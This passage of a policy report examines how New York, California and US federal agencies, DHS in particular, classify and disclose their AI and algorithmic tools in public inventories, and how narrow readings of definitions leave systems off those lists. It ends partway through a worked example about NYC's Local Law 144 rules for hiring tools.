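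New York State had the same problem across its government. Its elected Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who audits state and New York City agencies, published an audit of the state's AI governance in April 2025. It covered January 2019 to November 2024 and looked closely at four agencies, as Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes. Auditors found no inventory of the state's AI, although the Office of Information Technology Services had issued an AI policy in January 2024.

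*New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025), a post on the law blog NYPPL, gives a fuller account. The technology office learned about a system only when an agency wanted to buy something or asked for help, and it let the agency decide whether the system was AI. The office was still working out how to compile an inventory. None of the four agencies kept a formal list, though two gave the auditors informal ones.

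Contractors create a further gap. DiNapoli's 2023 audit of New York City, which City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) summarises, found that the city's Department of Buildings reported using no AI but let approved façade inspectors use it. The department told the auditors it did not believe it was responsible for overseeing this use, and it kept no record of the inspectors' tools. This looks partly like a narrow reading, because the department had a view about where its duty ended. But it is fair to ask whose use counts, and many people would not expect a building regulator to list software that a private engineer uses.

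Registers outside the United States seem to have similar weaknesses, though the evidence is thinner. Das and colleagues cite studies of Dutch public bodies that found selective disclosure, limited access and very uneven management of algorithm registers. "Selective disclosure" could mean that officials read the categories narrowly, left systems out deliberately, or were busy and listed only what seemed worth listing.

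Das and colleagues also cite a comparison of British and Chinese registers, which found that some registers inform the public while others help regulators coordinate or approve products before sale. This difference probably affects how people read the categories, because a public body can keep using a tool it leaves off a purely informative register, whereas a company cannot sell a product that must be registered before sale if it leaves the product out.

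### Systems that agencies decided were not AI

Of the four state agencies in DiNapoli's 2025 audit, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had done the most to govern AI. According to NYPPL, it had an AI committee and internal policies on assessing risk, and it was the only one of the four to require periodic reviews of AI systems. It had also written its own definition of AI, but it exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, telling auditors it did not consider the software AI.

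The state's definition, however, explicitly includes systems that use computer vision to gather information from digital images and make recommendations based on it. The DMV had not consulted the technology office about the exemption.

This is the clearest narrow reading in any of these audits. The software existed, the department knew about the policy, and it had decided the software was exempt, a decision the auditors could check against the state's own wording. The department's motive is much less clear. Police forces and licensing offices have used facial recognition for many years, so staff may have thought of it as ordinary software that predates the current excitement about AI. The DMV generally disagreed with the audit's findings but accepted the recommendation to review the software with the technology office.

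The exemption meant that the department's own safeguards did not apply to the software. It did not affect a public list, because the state had none. But if the DMV had compiled an inventory using its own definition, it would presumably have left out a facial recognition system, and readers would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

This may have happened at the best-organised of the four agencies because a department needs a definition of AI before it can use one to exclude a system. The state's Office for the Aging gave older people a voice-activated companion that starts conversations and remembers what they say. The office was unsure whether the device counted as AI under the state's policy, but the auditors had no doubt that it did. If the office had left the device off a list, the cause would have been confusion rather than a narrow definition.

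Auditors could not determine whether leaving one product out of the Department of Transportation's inventory would have been an error. The vendor told them that the product used AI for other customers but not in the version it was setting up for the department, and they did not have enough information to settle the question. A count of missing systems would group all three cases together, although only the DMV had clearly chosen a narrower definition than the state's.

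The DMV also risked little. In the decision model's terms, a check was unlikely, since the audit looked closely at only four agencies over almost six years. The penalty was a recommendation to talk to another department. DiNapoli has proposed a law requiring regular independent audits of state agencies' AI, which would make checks more likely but would not by itself add a penalty.

The 2023 city audit shows that the body collecting disclosures, and not just the organisation using a system, can read the definition narrowly. In 2020, agencies reported 23 algorithmic tools to the city, but the city left seven of them (30%) off its public list, according to City & State. The Department of Probation had reported tools that did not appear on the list, and the audit found that the city had advised that they did not need to be disclosed.

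Here, the agency interpreted its duty broadly enough to report the tools, but central officials took a narrower view and removed the entries. They may have been right about the law, but the case shows that central review may not remedy narrow readings by agencies. Auditors could see the removals only because they had both the agencies' submissions and the published list. Anyone with the public list alone would have assumed that Probation had nothing to report.

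The same audit found that the Department of Education had not reported Teach to One 360, a tool that uses AI to create personalised lesson plans. The department may have read the rule narrowly, reasoning that a lesson plan is not a decision about policy, or it may have overlooked the tool. The auditors also found that tools still in a pilot phase could escape disclosure. Because that gap is in the rule itself, an agency could leave out its pilots without reading the rule narrowly.

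### Three tests in New York City

New York City now publishes its list of algorithmic tools under Local Law 35, which the City Council passed after the period covered by the 2020 list. The latest edition, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), splits the legal definition into three criteria. A tool must use machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar data analysis method. It must make or help make decisions about policies and how to carry them out. Those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. Agencies have to report only the tools that meet all three criteria, so each criterion can shorten the list.

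The office's rules give agencies worked examples, which few other rules do. A dashboard that managers use to move staff between neighbourhoods fails the first criterion, because displaying performance figures is not the kind of analysis the criterion requires. A statistical study of which clients have bad outcomes fails the second if managers only read the results. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down fails the third, because it has no material effect on the public.

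These examples should reduce honest disagreement, but an agency could also use them as a guide to what it can leave out. A department that gives managers a risk score might describe the score as research for them to consider. The vehicle example is also debatable, because a breakdown could affect the public's safety if the vehicles were ambulances.

The second criterion is broad in that it covers tools that only assist with a decision. The Administration for Children's Services reports a model that ranks open child-protection investigations by the likelihood of severe harm. Reviewers use the ranking to choose about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality check. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, and the model plays no part in decisions about services for families. An agency applying the federal "principal basis" test could argue that such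 a model was not high-impact, but it belongs on the list under the city's wording.

Some agencies report more than they probably have to. The city comptroller's office, which is separate from DiNapoli's, listed a tool that adds captions to its social media videos. In the worked examples, a chatbot's answers to residents count as having a material effect because they give the public information. Captions might meet the third criterion by the same logic, but they don't seem to assist with any decision. The office was reporting for the first time and may well have listed everything out of caution.

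For 2025, 58 agencies took part, and 39 reported no tools. The city lists each of those 39 with a zero, which is much better than leaving them out because it shows that they responded. But readers cannot tell whether an agency had no algorithmic tools or had several that it thought failed one of the three criteria. A zero is not surprising from the Conflicts of Interest Board, but it is more notable from the Department of Finance and the Housing Authority, where an auditor with time for only a few visits might start.

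The Department of Probation also reported none. It may have stopped using the tools it reported in 2020, or the advice it received that year may have become its settled view of what the law requires, much as Edelman's account would predict. A short written record of each decision to exclude a tool would let an auditor find out which happened.

### What a rising count can show

DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on the city on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, and that officials still had no agreed definition of AI. Lawrence and colleagues note that an earlier city task force on automated decisions broke apart largely because its members could not agree on what they were supposed to examine.

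The follow-up also found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest Local Law 35 report contained a record number of tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the comptroller wanted a list of all the AI tools that agencies use, while the law requires agencies to report only those that meet its three criteria. The number of tools reported therefore does not show how many tools the agencies left out.

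| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one | Tools per reporting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 | 4.5 |

The count probably rose because agencies used more algorithms, became better at reporting the ones they had, and read the criteria more broadly. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, which runs the exercise, reported one tool in 2023 and eight in 2025, accounting for 7 of the 40 tools added over those two years. It presumably understands the criteria best, so some of its increase may come from better reporting. The police department reported three tools in both years.

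The total number of reported tools can also rise while individual agencies report fewer. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2024) recorded one tool at the School Construction Authority for 2023, but the authority reported none for 2025. It could have retired the tool, replaced it with something simpler or decided that the tool no longer qualified. Some comparisons between agencies are unreliable because the city moved its Public Engagement Unit from the Mayor's Office to the Department of Social Services in the 2023 report.

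The federal total is even harder to interpret. Das and colleagues count 710 entries in the 2023 inventory and 3,611 in the 2025 one. But GAO had counted 1,241 for fiscal year 2022, so the total seems to have dropped by more than 40% before it rose. Some of the apparent drop occurred because GAO's figure included uses that agencies did not release to the public, as well as 277 research projects that they should have left out.

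Wider participation explains part of the later rise. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 21 agencies submitted uses in 2023 and 41 did in 2025. The total given earlier covers 56 agencies, perhaps because it includes some that filed without listing any individual uses. In 2023, agencies listed an average of about 34 uses each. At that rate, the 20 additional agencies would have added about 680 entries, or less than a quarter of the increase. The real share is probably smaller, since all 13 large agencies already took part in 2023 and the newcomers were midsize or small.

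Most of the growth must therefore have come from agencies that already reported. Some of them certainly bought more AI. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI, talent, transparency, and flexibility remain vital* presents the Brookings author's view that some of the rise came from clearer guidelines. Other agencies may have split one system into several entries. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the 2024 total was probably too high because agencies often confused systems with uses. The Department of Energy, for example, recorded an AI-assisted word processor more than once.

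An inventory inflated in this way can still omit AI uses. For example, an agency might list its word processor several times but leave out a fraud model, making the inventory longer but less useful. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) suggests that self-reported inventories are better evidence of which uses an agency formally acknowledges than of which offices routinely rely on AI. However, they give more reliable and detailed information about the uses they include than the paper's own method, which looks for signs of AI in the text of public documents.

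New York City's entries give the month when the agency first used each tool, which could help separate new use from late reporting. The Administration for Children's Services first used its model for planning family conferences in February 2025, so that entry reflects new use. If a tool first used in 2018 didn't appear until the 2025 list, the agency would have either reported it late or changed its mind about whether it qualified. An auditor could find every such tool by comparing the four annual lists, then ask the agency why it had left the tool out.

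## Government inventories that were repeated or revised

California's state government found no high-risk automated systems in its first inventory of them. When it repeated the inventory, it found six in use. Agencies had already been using some of them at the first count, including software that the state's prisons had relied on for at least a decade.

Two inventories taken under the same legal definition are unusually informative because a wider legal category can't explain a change in the answers. If a system was running during both counts but appears only in the second, the agency had something to report the first time. Unless the agency recorded its reasons for the omission, several explanations remain possible, including carelessness and secrecy.

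California's legislature added a general definition of AI that took effect in January 2025, but it did not change the California Government Code's definition of a high-risk system. Such a system must produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and materially affect people. It must also "assist or replace" human decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

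### California's first answer

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) gives the results of the first survey. In 2024 the department emailed 204 state bodies, put the legal definition on the form and sent weekly reminders. It received 198 replies, none of which listed a high-risk system.

The news organisation CalMatters (2025) soon found reasons to doubt the survey's results. The prison department and the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had both reported using no high-risk systems. But the prison department was using COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores prisoners on factors linked to reoffending. The Employment Development Department had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters before it paused 1.1 million claims over the 2020 holidays. A state analysis later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

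Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves. Porat's department might know that an agency had a contract for a system, but not whether or how the agency used it.

CalMatters also noted that legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This is weaker evidence because the estimates concerned a different bill. Porat suggested that they might reflect systems agencies were considering for the future. But the inventory law also covers systems that are only proposed, so any firm plans should have appeared in the survey.

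In their CalMatters guest commentary *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), the researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson say they asked the state for the data behind the zero. They received one spreadsheet, which had "no" for every agency in a column headed "Is ADS used" (ADS stands for automated decision system). The spreadsheet doesn't show whether the prison department's staff thought COMPAS did not meet some part of the definition or just gave the quickest answer.

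### What the second survey found

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, the report on the second survey, covers 182 agencies. Of these, 175 replied and the department excused the other seven, mostly because a parent body had answered for them. The second survey covered fewer agencies than the first mainly because the department counted the California State University once, whereas it had previously contacted 24 campuses and offices separately.

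Four agencies reported eight systems between them. Three of the six in use belong to the prison department, and an informed reader would have struggled to exclude them from the inventory. State regulations require staff to use two of them, COMPAS and the California Static Risk Assessment. The second uses age, gender and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole. People with the highest score cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes and face stricter supervision on parole. The third recommends how to punish parole violations and whether to discharge someone from parole.

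The law covers even systems that only assist a decision, which weakens an argument the prison department could make, that COMPAS only identifies a prisoner's needs and staff can override it. The argument also would not justify leaving out a score that bars people from a programme.

The unemployment department may have left its fraud algorithm out of its survey answer for a different reason. In 2025 it refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the algorithm, saying that the information could help criminals. If the same concern explains its survey answer, the omission was deliberate and did not depend on how anyone read "high-risk". But the department never gave that reason for its answer, and the second inventory describes its Thomson Reuters system in some detail.

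The California State University uses the other two active systems. Proctorio flags possible cheating in online exams, and a Turnitin tool estimates whether a student's work came from AI. The two remaining entries are a cannabis-packaging checker still in development and a discontinued experiment with screening job applicants.

### Whether closer review explains the increase

KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the technology department attributed the higher count to evaluating agencies' answers more thoroughly, including by meeting with them. But the steps it described were not designed to find systems that agencies had not reported.

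The department first checked that each submission reporting a high-risk system was complete. It then prepared questions about whether the automated features were switched on, whether they materially affected people, which area of life they affected, and how their output fed into a decision. Staff met the agencies to go through the answers. If an agency concluded that its system did not qualify as high-risk, the department explained how to amend the submission. If the agency confirmed that it did, the department added the system to the inventory.

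The review covered only the ten agencies that had reported something, six of which later withdrew everything they had submitted. The other 165 agencies that replied reported nothing, and the department describes no interviews with any of them. Like the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat, the review checked what people had filed. If all eight listed systems were in the original submissions, the number of systems fell from 15 to eight during the review.

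The process could have added a few entries. An official who came to discuss COMPAS might have mentioned the other risk score, and agencies could file a supplemental response after the deadline. The department does not say how many systems it learned about in these ways. Unless it was most of them, the increase happened because agencies answered the survey itself differently.

Publicity is a likely reason that COMPAS and the unemployment fraud tool appeared in the next inventory, since CalMatters had named both. But it had not named Proctorio or Turnitin. In the first survey, 22 university campuses and offices replied separately and none reported a high-risk system. A single reply for the whole university may have come from staff who knew more about what the campuses were using, or who had more time to look.

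Clearer guidance may also have helped. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, a Q&A for agencies, includes three worked examples. One is a system that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits, fairly similar to the unemployment department's tool. The guidance is undated, so agencies may already have had it for the first survey. It requires a reply even from agencies with no high-risk systems, but refers anyone who needs help interpreting the law to their own lawyers.

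The second list may still be incomplete. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems missing from it. One is an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. It seems to fit the definition well if it produces a score. The other predicts the risk level of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes, and whether they use too few services. It is harder to classify because the state might use the predictions only to decide whom to contact. Both authors oppose relying on transparency rules to regulate such systems, but anyone could check their examples against the law if the state published how it uses the two systems.

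KPBS notes other absences, including the university's ChatGPT contract and Poppy, the state's AI assistant for its employees. These are probably outside the definition as long as people use them for drafting and research. But general-purpose tools can fall within it. In the university's discontinued experiment, one campus had customised a chatbot to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications.

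### The seven systems that agencies withdrew

The second report is also useful because it includes a written exclusion decision for each withdrawal. The six agencies withdrew seven systems, and the technology department agreed with every decision.

| Agency and system | Main reason given | Does it fit the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation: Traffic Mobility Insights | Informs broad research and affects no individual | Yes, if the description is right |
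| Transportation: Vulnerable Roadside Users | The same | Yes, if the description is right |
| Institute for Regenerative Medicine: SentinelOne | Monitors cybersecurity | Yes |
| California Science Center: Avigilon Control Center | Automated features are switched off, with no plans to use them | Yes |
| Health Care Access and Information: funding portal | Uses no AI, modelling or analytics to determine eligibility | Probably |
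| Finance: bill analysis | Has no material effect on people and no simplified output | Probably, but the agency gives no supporting facts |
| Rehabilitation: case analytics and modelling | Uses only compilations of data | Doubtful |

Most of these withdrawals look sound. The law expressly excludes firewalls and antivirus software, which is an even stronger reason for withdrawing SentinelOne than the one the agency gave. The case for withdrawing the funding portal is slightly less certain because the agency's statement covers only eligibility. The portal might still qualify if it used analytics to rank eligible applicants.

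The Department of Rehabilitation, which helps disabled people find work, gives the least convincing reason. California's law excludes a "compilation of data" but includes processes derived from data analytics and statistical modelling, and the system's full name is Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling. The name may be misleading, and the system may only draw charts for managers, but the department could have settled the question with a sentence describing the system's output.

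The Department of Transportation wrote that Traffic Mobility Insights does not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions, but the law says "assist" without "substantially". The extra word looks like loose drafting, because the department's almost identical statement about its other system leaves it out. It made no difference here, since the system affects no individual and so falls outside the definition anyway. But the technology department published the statement without correcting it, and another agency could copy the stricter wording for a system that does affect people.

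One of the technology department's review questions could exclude far more systems. The question is whether an agency used a simplified output for "immediate decision making" or a more complex one as part of a wider review. The law doesn't make this distinction, and a score that feeds into a wider review still assists the decision. Applied strictly, the question could have removed some of the best-known systems on the list. The unemployment department describes its fraud score as one of many factors, and prison staff are told never to rely on COMPAS alone. The technology department kept both systems on the list, so it evidently did not treat the question as decisive.

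The report is also unclear about which decisions count. It says that the six areas named in the law "do not include" others, such as tax. This seems to treat the list as complete, although the law introduces it with "including", which normally introduces examples. The department may only have meant that the law does not mention tax, since its own review question includes the phrase "not limited to", its guidance covers decisions about benefits, and the inventory lists systems for unemployment insurance and cannabis packaging. Still, a tax official could reasonably conclude from the sentence about tax that there was nothing to report. Neither of the state's main tax agencies was among the ten that reported a system, though the report does not show that either had one that qualified.

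Six of the ten California agencies that reported anything had initially read the definition broadly and included systems they later decided did not qualify, such as a security product whose automated features were switched off. Agencies that reported too much had to attend a meeting and write an explanation, but there was apparently no further follow-up with those that reported too little.

### The principal basis test at Homeland Security

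The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes much more about its exclusions. Its agencies include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), so how its systems are classified can matter a great deal to the people they affect.

The federal definition has changed since 2024 but still centres on the phrase "principal basis". Under OMB's earlier memorandum, M-24-10, AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation that significantly affected matters such as liberty or privacy. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* explains that a separate "safety-impacting" category used the same phrase. In April 2025, under the current administration, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which combined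 the two categories into "high-impact" but kept the principal basis test, the wording that critics most dislike.

Both memorandums also listed uses that agencies should presume are covered. OMB's current list has 15 categories, and several describe everyday work at DHS, including identifying criminal suspects, tracking vehicles in public spaces, assessing the risk posed by people seeking to enter the country, and translating conversations that directly inform an official decision.

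When an agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact, its chief AI officer must give OMB the written determination on request. M-25-21 also tells agencies to publish a summary of each determination and its justification. However, OMB's later reporting instructions set a publication deadline only for waivers, which exempt a high-impact use from particular safeguards. The instructions also list no inventory field for explaining an exclusion. DHS publishes explanations anyway, though not for every use.

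DHS was already reading the principal basis test narrowly under M-24-10, according to Just Security. The department had first presumed that all uses of AI in immigration affected people's rights, then withdrew that label from many of them after applying the test. For example, it excluded a system that detects people, animals and vehicles at the border because a CBP agent reviews the output before making a decision. Just Security objects that the system's whole purpose is to start a process that can end in someone's detention.

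By January 2026, DHS had 205 active AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that 51 were high-impact, 108 were not, and 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Of the 97 uses that DHS classified as or presumed to be high-impact, it therefore excluded 46 (47%) from the high-impact category.

In the 2024 DHS inventory, 39 of 158 active uses (about 25%) affected rights or safety. The high-impact share in January 2026 was also about 25%, so it does not show that DHS had become stricter about the label. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the test and the mix of systems had both changed, but there was no obvious sharp drop after M-25-21.

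### The argument over ELITE

One of the 46 excluded uses is ELITE, a tool that ICE bought from Palantir and began using in June 2025. According to its DHS inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a language model extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants. Officers review the resulting leads and decide which to act on. DHS argues that the AI produces only standardised address data, that officers check its work, and that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation.

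The department has a good textual argument. M-25-21 applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, and it requires agencies to evaluate the AI's specific output. If the AI in ELITE only copies an address from a warrant into a database, the warrant is still the reason for an arrest. The word "principal" must also exclude some contributions to a decision. If every contribution counted, software that corrected the spelling in an arrest report might be high-impact.

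Just Security answers that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, because a decision can have several. It also points out that people tend to defer to automated outputs, which makes human review a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the officers' review alone cannot determine whether this use qualifies.

DHS's entry for ELITE is also not entirely consistent. DHS describes the output as both "enriched leads" and "normalized address data". It first denies that the output is "a principal basis" for decisions, then ends its justification by denying that it is "a primary basis", a standard that sounds harder to meet. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest people* describes a more powerful tool that identifies targets and relies on "confidence scores" to direct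 enforcement. DHS's account of the output is incomplete if AI produces those scores. If ordinary rules produce them, the scores fall outside the federal definition of AI, though they may affect the person at the address just as much.

Even an address can be important, because officers may go to the wrong home if the model extracts the wrong one and nobody compares it with the warrant. DHS's reading is reasonable if officers check each address against the source, but much weaker if they usually accept what appears on the screen. The department could support its case by publishing how often officers correct or reject an address.

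Other critics object to the definition itself. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would leave less room for argument, but it would cover many minor tools, each of which would then need testing, an impact assessment and monitoring.

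DHS explains its classification of ELITE but not that of another Palantir product, which summarises tips from the public and recommends a category for each. In *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, DHS labels this tool simply "not high-impact", even though it helps staff find urgent tips more quickly. The label may be correct, because sorting tips is not clearly on OMB's presumption list. But DHS gives this label to 108 active uses, more than twice the 46 that it presumed to be high-impact and then excluded. The 108 may include some for which DHS decided that the presumption never applied.

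DHS does label some of its AI uses high-impact. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement. The department also applied the label to Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint recognition app for ICE and CBP agents, although ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment.

### What DHS changed in July 2026

OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. DHS published a revised inventory in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. OMB's definition was the same for both, so any change in a label came from the department.

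DHS moved a few uses, including CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". The department gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published in January. The *Glossary* of DHS AI Explorer, a website that republishes the inventory, describes this category as uses that the chief AI officer has reviewed "with justification provided". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

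The department did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. It said the tool works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. That is plausible when an officer is looking up an old application, but less convincing when the tool's facial recognition finds the same face under two names, because the match could be the main reason the officer suspects fraud. The single label for the whole tool does not distinguish between these uses.

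ICE's licence-plate tool kept its high-impact label but moved from "deployed" back to "pilot", again without explanation. DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. As a pilot, the tool could qualify for an exemption from the required safeguards. The inventory's risk questions also no longer applied to it, and ICE removed its answers, which had all read "in-progress". The change of stage limited what the public could see, much as a narrower reading of "high-impact" would have.

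The timing is suspicious, though ICE may have scaled the tool back because the safeguards were not ready, which would be a sensible response to the deadline. The number of officers and cameras using the tool before and after the change would help show whether ICE reduced its use or only changed how it described the tool.

TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool that went live on 11 June, was the only use that moved up to high-impact. DHS gave no reason for the upgrade but published information about the tool's safeguards. Bowman said the inventory had become more honest in this case, but criticised DHS for marking an appeal process as "not applicable", because a mistake could stop someone from travelling.

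ICE's translation service shows why it helps to keep old versions of an inventory. In January DHS listed the service as not yet deployed, but in its July inventory it reported that ICE had been using it since June 2025. DHS seems to have listed the same tool in its 2024 inventory, where it said the tool did not affect people's rights. DHS now classes it as high-impact, so the department's reading of this use has broadened since then. But the January entry gave the wrong stage for the tool, so DHS did not have to answer the risk questions.

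Some entries left the active list. DHS retired ICE's Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants' likelihood of absconding since 2019, and a résumé-screening tool introduced only that January. These are real changes in use if the agency has stopped using the tools. DHS also deleted AskTSA, which helped staff sort and summarise customers' questions, without saying why. OMB's instructions require agencies to list a retired use for one more year, but AskTSA might have qualified for collective reporting as a common office use. DHS could have clarified this in a short note.

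### Exclusions across the federal government

For comparison with the DHS figures, OMB's consolidated 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. AI Analytics also counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. Those 110 are about 3% of all uses in the inventory, but about 20% if the total includes only them and the 445 high-impact uses.

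| Inventory | High-impact | Presumed but excluded | Excluded, as a share of these two groups | Excluded, as a share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, active uses, January 2026 | 51 | 46 | 47% | 22% |
| Whole government, all stages, 2025 | 445 | 110 | 20% | 3% |

The fourth column is more useful for judging narrow readings because most of the 3,611 uses were never candidates for the high-impact label. The two rows are not exactly comparable because the government-wide figures include DHS and count retired systems. If OMB's file still contained the 46 exclusions that DHS reported in January, the rest of the government excluded at most 64 uses and classified 390 as high-impact, an exclusion rate of at most about 14%.

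DHS may have a higher exclusion rate because it reads the test more narrowly. The rate may also be higher because many of its uses involve law enforcement and immigration, which feature heavily in OMB's presumption list, or because it is more willing than other agencies to acknowledge that the presumption applied. An agency that marked all its doubtful cases "not high-impact" without acknowledging the presumption would have an exclusion rate of zero.

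The Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its 447 AI uses (0.4%) as high-impact, while the Department of Veterans Affairs classified 215 of 367 (59%). Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and treats patients directly, so some of the difference surely reflects how the two departments use AI, but a gap this large deserves an explanation.

High-impact uses also fell as a share of the government's inventory, from roughly 16% in 2024, when the older categories applied, to 12% in 2025. Nearly half of this decline came from NASA's broader reading of what belongs in the inventory, which makes the decline weaker evidence that the new category was narrower. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, because it had started to include research projects, and only one of them was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

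Agencies also disclosed little about many of the uses they labeled high-impact. For each safeguard that AI Analytics examined, agencies gave no answer for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. Many of those blanks may be legitimate because some of the uses were not fully deployed. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445.

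## Outside searches for hiring-tool audits in New York City

An employer that decides its hiring software falls outside the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) can publish nothing about it, whereas a federal agency that decides a tool is not high-impact usually still has to list it. Researchers have searched employers' websites for the required disclosures, but when they find none, they usually can't tell whether the employer broke the law, read it narrowly or had nothing to disclose.

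### What employers must publish

Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

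The auditor compares results for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance to the next stage. Their selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.9. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio. But federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the "four-fifths rule"), so a poor result could prompt an investigation or a lawsuit under other laws.

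The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows employers to notify candidates through a general notice on their jobs page. It also limits the law to people who have applied for a specific position, so software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply is exempt.

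Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so an employer that used one unaudited tool for a year could be fined about $550,000. Employers do not send their audits to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of them.

### How "substantially assist" became three tests

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its final rule of April 2023, the department said that an employer meets this standard if it does any one of three things:

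1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

Under this rule, a score worth a third of the final mark may not count as substantially assisting a decision, though many people would say it does. An employer that leaves out a tool for this reason is applying the rule as written, so the regulator, not the employer, narrowed the category.

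The first draft from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, published in September 2022, already contained the three tests, so the public comments on it cannot show who first proposed them. *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) includes an October 2022 letter in which ADP, a large payroll and human-resources company, welcomed the wording because it confined the law to tools that are the main factor in a decision. Littler (2022), a law firm that represents employers, wrote that the draft would "define and limit" the standard.

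Civil-liberties groups objected to the tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) called them "unjustifiably narrower" than the law. In a comment on the department's page for the first draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could avoid the law by giving two tools equal weight, since neither would then be covered.

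In December 2022, the department's second draft narrowed the definition further. The third test had covered output that an employer used to "overrule or modify" a conclusion, and the department removed "or modify". It said only that it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus", and did not name anyone who had asked for the deletion.

In the next round of comments, some groups asked for a narrower rule and others for a broader one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to delete the second and third tests, which would have limited the rule to tools that an employer relies on solely. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, wanted "or modify" restored and the greatest-weight condition dropped. BABL AI, which sells bias audits and would gain from a broader law, wanted all three tests removed. It said that employers very rarely use tools in any of these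 ways, because recruiters normally see a score next to other information about the applicant.

The department kept the tests unchanged from December but broadened the definition of the technology the law covers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of the rulemaking, which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool. The letters partly fit that account, but the Chamber of Commerce did not get the much narrower definition it wanted.

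### Two employers with the same tool

Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring applications. Each combines the software's score with a recruiter's rating and a written test, all marked out of 100, and rejects anyone with a total below 60.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the tool's score | 40% | 40% |
| Weight of the recruiter's rating | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of the written test | 30% | 20% |
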